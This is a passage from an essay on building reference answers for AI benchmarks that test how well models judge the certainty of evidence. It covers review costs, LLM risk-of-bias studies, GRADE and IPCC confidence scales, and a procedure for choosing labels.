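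There is also no human comparison for certainty ratings, because the clinicians in MedEvidence only chose among the five classes and the specialists in DeepFact judged whether claims had support. Trained GRADE raters often disagree, so some of the models' mismatches with Cochrane's ratings are probably no worse than a second careful rater's. Researchers could find out how many by having independent raters assess the same evidence and grading their ratings the same way as the models' answers.

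## What it costs and which questions justify it

A new systematic review takes more than a year on average. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 published medical reviews listed in PROSPERO, a public register. They took an average of 67.3 weeks from registered start to publication, with a range from 6 to 186 weeks.

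This is elapsed time, so it includes the wait for journal editors and weeks when the reviewers were busy with other jobs. Later papers have treated it as working time. Polzak and colleagues write of 67 weeks of "intensive human effort", and *A new taxonomy was developed for overlap across 'overviews of systematic reviews'* equates 67.5 weeks with about 2,700 hours, or 40 hours a week. Borah and colleagues themselves cite time logs for 37 reviews by specialists at a private company, with a median of 1,110 hours. A test maker who took a reference answer from the taxonomy paper would have a figure more than twice that median.

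The taxonomy paper also cites an estimate of $141,000 per review and notes that Canada's health research agency used to award grants of C$100,000 for one. These figures are rough guides at best, since SEI, an environmental research institute, describes published estimates of the resources needed as largely anecdotal. *Resource use during systematic review production varies widely* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Ellen and colleagues, 2021) found 34 studies on the subject. Administration, study selection, data extraction and critical appraisal took the most resources, while the literature search took less.

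Teams also tend to underestimate how long a review takes. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* reports that teams reviewing animal studies expected to need a median of 6.8 months, but took 11.5 months to submit a manuscript and 16.2 to publish it.

### Cheaper ways to get a label

Copying a conclusion from an existing review costs far less than commissioning a new review. Polzak and colleagues spent about 20 minutes on each MedEvidence question, or roughly 95 hours for all 284. At $50 an hour, that is less than $5,000. Commissioning the 100 reviews behind those questions at $141,000 each would have cost $14.1 million.

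The price is low only if someone has already reviewed the topic. Polzak and colleagues started from 6,709 Cochrane publications and used only 100. A test maker also has to check each review's quality before using it. *Physical exercise therapy for autism spectrum disorder* assessed 50 systematic reviews on that topic and rated none high quality, 17 moderate, 24 low and 9 critically low.

If no usable review exists, a test maker could commission a shortened one. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applied common shortcuts to 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses containing 16,088 studies. Searching only PubMed would have kept 88.6% of the studies, and excluding those with fewer than 100 people would have kept 52.3%. Using only the largest trial in each meta-analysis, which amounts to a single-source label, would have kept 15.6%. These figures don't measure how many answers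 would be wrong, because a large trial may carry most of the weight. Still, a PubMed search looks like a much safer shortcut than relying on one trial.

The table compares the options. The costs in the first three rows are rough guesses.

| Option | Cost per question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop contested questions | Minutes, to find the conflict | The test can't measure justified doubt |
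| Accept a range | Minutes, to choose the limits | It suits only numerical answers |
| Add a second source | About double the work on the label | Someone must still decide if the two disagree |
| Copy a rating from a review | About 20 minutes | Many topics have no sound, current review |
| Commission a new review | About $141,000 per review, which may serve several questions | The answer arrives after a year or more |

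Accepting a range of answers or requiring two sources takes less work and is often good enough for settled facts, as in the revision of SimpleQA by Haas and colleagues. But a range can't represent doubt about whether a drug works at all, and a second source adds almost no evidence if it repeats the same weak trial as the first.

### Can models judge the risk of bias?

Models could make new ratings much cheaper if they did the work well. Researchers have mostly tested them on one step, judging the risk of bias in a single trial. With RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for this, reviewers answer questions in five areas, such as randomisation and missing data, and fixed rules turn the answers into "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". An older version uses similar categories.

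Four studies compared models' judgements with those in Cochrane reviews: *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025); *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025); *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025); and *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026).

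| Study | Model | Trials | Agreement on the overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | 100 | 41% |
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75 | 50.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | 57.5% and 70% |
| Lai and colleagues | o3-mini-high | 29 | 79.3% and 86.2% |

Huang and colleagues report one figure for the effect of being assigned to a treatment (57.5%) and another for the effect of following it (70%), because RoB 2 can assess either. Lai and colleagues report two figures because they ran the model twice.

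Some of these figures are worse than they look. In the study by Rose and colleagues, Cochrane's reviewers rated 53 of the 75 trials high risk, so a program that always answered "high" would have agreed with them 71% of the time, against 51% for GPT-4o. In the study by Huang and colleagues, always answering "some concerns" would have scored 60% on the first set of trials, and always answering "high risk" would have scored 100% on the second, because Cochrane had rated all 20 of those trials high risk.

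The highest figures come from an easier task. Lai and colleagues merged "some concerns" and "high risk" into one category, leaving two. When Rose and colleagues merged the corresponding categories, GPT-4o's agreement rose from 50.7% to 70.7%. But the agreement expected by chance also rose, from 37.1% to 62.2%, so kappa only increased from 0.215 to 0.223. The model o3-mini-high does seem to have done better than GPT-4o on a two-way choice, though with only 29 trials and a different version of the tool.

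Disagreement between human reviewers explains part of the gap. Rose and colleagues cite earlier estimates of reviewer agreement that range from 16% to 81%. However, Huang and colleagues had three trained reviewers judge the same trials as Cochrane, and their consensus matched Cochrane's overall judgement on 85% of the first set and all of the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement was well below both figures.

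Clear rules seem to help models. Claude often answered RoB 2's detailed questions correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from them. When Huang and colleagues applied the tool's rules to Claude's answers, agreement on the second set rose from 70% to 90%. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* found that two models agreed most closely with people on checklists with well-defined criteria. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) considers changing the checklist, for example by splitting questions that contain several conditions.

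Claude took 1.9 minutes per trial, while the human reviewers took 31.5. All four models are old, and current ones may well do much better. A test maker can check this by running a current model on a few dozen trials that people have already judged, and comparing its score with the best score possible from giving every trial the same answer.

### Model-made certainty ratings and whole reviews

Rating certainty takes more than judging bias. In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) present a system in which several AI agents help experts write clinical guidelines. They tested it on 12 sets of evidence from eye-care guidelines by NICE, the body that writes guidance for England's health service. Two agents rated each set with GRADE, and a senior specialist stepped in where they disagreed. The final ratings matched NICE's in 86.1% of cases, compared with 68.8% when one GPT-4.1 agent worked alone.

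That drop doesn't isolate the specialist's contribution, because the researchers removed the second agent at the same time. The 86.1% also comes from favourable conditions. Lin and colleagues tested each step separately using NICE's own materials, so earlier mistakes in the search or data extraction couldn't affect the agents' results. Even so, 86.1% is much better than the risk-of-bias studies would suggest. Each of the 300 evidence profiles took only about 25 seconds, and the specialist accounted for half of that time.

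Other researchers have automated most of a review. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a system called otto-SR, which uses GPT-4.1 to select studies and o3-mini to extract data, according to the UBC Wiki. A conference abstract with the same title states that otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, the equivalent of about 12 years of ordinary work. It extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people. One update took 20 minutes, according to Price (2025), in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, which summarises a news report in *Nature*.

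otto-SR found 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had 64. After people had checked its selections and data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Its risk-of-bias judgements reached an agreement of 0.98 by a measure called Gwet's AC2. That can't be set beside the percentages in the table, since AC2 can be very high when most judgements fall in the same category. But finding studies and copying numbers are large parts of a reviewer's work, and here the models seem to have been better than people.

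Models could sensibly search, extract data and propose a rating with reasons, while people check the ratings. If each check took half an hour, 284 questions would take 142 hours. This is more work than copying from Cochrane, but it would allow questions on topics that Cochrane has never reviewed.

### When models write the labels for other models

If a model writes the reference answers, a test can measure similarity to that model. Suppose model A gives the right certainty level for 80% of claims, and a test maker uses its ratings as the reference answers. If A gives the same ratings when tested, it scores 100%. Model B is right on 90% of claims, and its mistakes are independent of A's. B matches A on the 72% of claims where both are right, plus the few where both choose the same wrong level, so it scores about 73%, 27 points below A, even though it is more accurate.

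Real models don't always repeat their own judgements, which would shrink A's advantage. In the study by Rose and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the same overall risk-of-bias judgement twice in only 74.7% of the trials. But models from the same developer or trained on the same data may share mistakes, so using another model as the labeller doesn't fully solve the problem.

A second model can't catch a mistake it also makes. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, two agents extracted the data, and a program alerted the expert when they disagreed. Every remaining error was a number that both agents had left out, so the program raised no alert.

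People need to rate a random sample of claims, including claims on which the models agree, without seeing the model's answers. If 20% of the labels in the sample are wrong, the test maker should report that figure with the scores. It also helps to use a labelling model whose developer has no model in the comparison.

### Stale labels, false precision and noisy scores

A label taken from a systematic review is already old when a test maker copies it. *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* cites a median of 8 months between search and publication for reviews published in 2013, down from 14 months in 2008. Cochrane once aimed to update its reviews every two years but, as Borah and colleagues note, now prioritizes the most clinically important ones.

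The reviews in MedEvidence date from 2014 to 2024. Their age does little harm in MedEvidence because models get the same studies the reviewers had, but it would matter in a test of what models remember. Checking all 284 questions for new reviews once a year would take about 24 hours, at five minutes per question. An automated system could also flag questions when it finds new studies on them.

Even a careful source can contain mistakes. Lai and colleagues found a typographical error in one of the Cochrane assessments they used as labels. After they corrected it, the model's accuracy in one area fell from 82.8% to 79.3%, because its answer had happened to match the error. A journal also retracted one of their 29 trials after the study ended.

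Certainty levels can make a score look more exact than it is. If two careful raters often choose different levels, a score of 73% rather than 71% is little reason to think a model judges evidence better. It seems better to keep the four levels and give partial credit for near misses than to merge them into two, because any rise in matches after merging may come entirely from chance, as the GPT-4o figures show.

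Expensive labels also mean fewer questions, and so noisier scores. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 62.4% on MedEvidence's 284 questions has a margin of error of 5.6 points either way. With the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, the margin would be 1.4 points. Reducing it to 2 points at this accuracy would take about 2,250 questions, or 750 hours of copying at 20 minutes each. The real margin on MedEvidence is probably somewhat wider, because several questions can come from one review and a model that misreads the topic may miss them all. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the noise, since both are tested on the same hard items.

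### Dependence on a few institutions

MedEvidence, MedREQAL and EvidenceAgentBench all take their labels from Cochrane, with good reason. Cochrane's handbook cites a random sample of 300 systematic reviews from November 2020, in which at least 20% gave no information about the years their search covered or about who had funded the review. Cochrane's own reviews reported their methods more completely than the others, but made up only 3% of the sample.

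When many tests rely on one publisher's ratings, that publisher's habits become the standard for all models. If Cochrane's reviewers tend to rate evidence too low, every test built on their ratings will favour excessive caution, and the tests will seem to confirm one another. Developers also know where the labels come from and can train on the same reviews. Adding ratings from NICE or the World Health Organization would help, especially for questions that two institutions have rated separately. Where they disagree, the test maker can accept either rating.

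### The IPCC scale and ClimateX

In 2010, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published guidance on how its authors should state the certainty of their conclusions. They first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement across the evidence and among experts as low, medium or high. They use the two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high.

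Confidence is highest when robust evidence comes with high agreement. The guidance doesn't assign a fixed level to every combination, so authors still need judgement, as GRADE raters do. But the scale can separate two reasons for doubt that might both lead to a "low" rating in GRADE. "Limited evidence, high agreement" describes a few studies that point the same way, while "robust evidence, low agreement" describes many good studies that conflict.

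Where the research allows it, IPCC authors also state a probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. A grader can therefore check a model's "80%" against an IPCC "likely", but not against a GRADE level. GRADE's wording guidance also uses "likely", but there it signals moderate certainty and has no percentage attached, so a test that mixes medical and climate questions has to tell the model which scale applies.

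Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) used the IPCC's ratings to build *ClimateX*, a set of 8,094 statements from the panel's latest reports. The model is given a statement without its confidence level and has to supply it. The best accuracy was 47%, and models were consistently too confident about statements that the IPCC had rated low or medium.

The models in that study are now several generations old. A single sentence also gives a model little to weigh, so a high score would mostly show that the model remembered the report or recognised the style of confident statements. Still, ClimateX shows that these labels can take little work to collect when a field's reports already include them. It has more than 28 times as many items as MedEvidence because the researchers could take the levels directly from the text.

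### GRADE applied to machine-learning studies

Most fields don't have such ratings, and making them from scratch is hard. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviews 2,289 studies of routing, which means choosing which part of a model, or which model or agent, should handle an input. It adapts GRADE to rate its conclusions.

They couldn't find a standard tool for judging bias in machine-learning studies, so they built one. It checks whether a study used fair comparisons, repeated its runs, reported both quality and cost, and showed that the routing itself caused the improvement. It also checks whether test questions leaked into the training data and whether others could reproduce the work. Of the 2,184 studies with a comparison to assess, 38% had a high risk of bias. Only 25% reported repeated runs or a margin of error for their main results.

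Mai and colleagues rated one of the review's eight main findings as moderate certainty, three as low and four as very low. The moderate-certainty finding, that most routers pick one option or a few instead of blending them all, is descriptive. All the claims about which methods work better were rated low or very low. A test maker who based an answer on one study's confident claim of improvement would probably have a much stronger label than the evidence supports.

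The adaptation also shows where GRADE fits badly. Mai and colleagues couldn't pool the effects because the studies used different tests and baselines, so they counted how many studies reported an improvement. They warn that such counts exaggerate the benefits. The starting level is also unclear. Comparative claims start at low certainty in the methods section, but every finding starts at high in the notes to the ratings table. In medicine, that two-level difference separates randomised trials from observational studies. Machine-learning researchers can easily run controlled experiments, so lack of randomisation is a poor reason to start low, and an unfair baseline is a much better reason to lower the rating.

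### Dates, law and history

A certainty scale doesn't help grade an answer about the date of a treaty. If two books give different dates, the test maker should check the signed document rather than average the dates or count how many books give each one.

Law needs a different kind of weighing. A court's ruling can settle a legal question because the court has the authority to settle it, even if most scholars think it reasoned badly. One recent judgment by a country's highest court can outweigh twenty earlier ones by lower courts, so methods for weighing studies, such as pooling results and checking for blinding, don't apply. The reference answer has to name the country and the date, since the law may change next year. If the courts haven't settled the point, a good reference answer gives the main positions and any lower-court rulings.

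Historians weigh evidence, but it rarely comes from randomized trials. Under GRADE's starting rule, almost every claim about the causes of a war would begin at low certainty and stay there, which would rate well-documented explanations no higher than speculation. Some of GRADE's questions are still useful. A historian can ask whether a witness had a reason to lie (bias), whether accounts conflict (inconsistency), whether a document concerns the event itself or a similar one (indirectness), and whether someone destroyed unwelcome records (much like publication bias).

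Historians have no common scale for rating the answers "high" or "moderate". A test maker who invents one will get numbers that look precise but mean little. For these questions, it is better to list the credible accounts, state which has more support and why, and have the grader check for those points.

### Choosing a label for each question

Most questions in a general test don't need elaborate labels. If 100 out of 1,000 questions need a certainty level and suitable reviews exist, copying the reviews' ratings takes about 33 hours. A test maker can also run a small trial first, labelling 50 questions both ways to see whether the models' ranking changes. The review-based labels for that trial take about 17 hours.

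The following steps sort the questions. The test maker first rewrites any vague question to specify the date, place, population and outcome it concerns.

1. If a reliable record settles the answer directly, use one source. Wout Weghorst's goal against Argentina needs only the match report.
2. If the answer is an estimate or interpretation on which credible sources differ, and the field has no accepted rating, use several sources. For deaths in the 1918 flu pandemic, the label should give the range of estimates and explain why they vary.
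3. If the answer depends on combining studies, and a sound, current review rates the evidence for that exact outcome, use the full certainty level. For whether free cataract surgery increases uptake, the label should read "increase, low certainty".
4. If the answer depends on combining studies but no usable review exists, exclude the question. An example is a drug with twenty conflicting stroke trials that nobody has reviewed.

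A question that matters enough can justify paying for a review at the last step. *Can we rely on the best trial?* suggests reserving the full process for crucial issues, or for the period before a large new trial, because resources are limited. Producing a test score will rarely justify a review by itself, but a review that doctors also need might be worth funding. The test maker should keep a list of excluded questions and check it when new reviews appear, since these are often the questions where it matters most whether a model expresses doubt.
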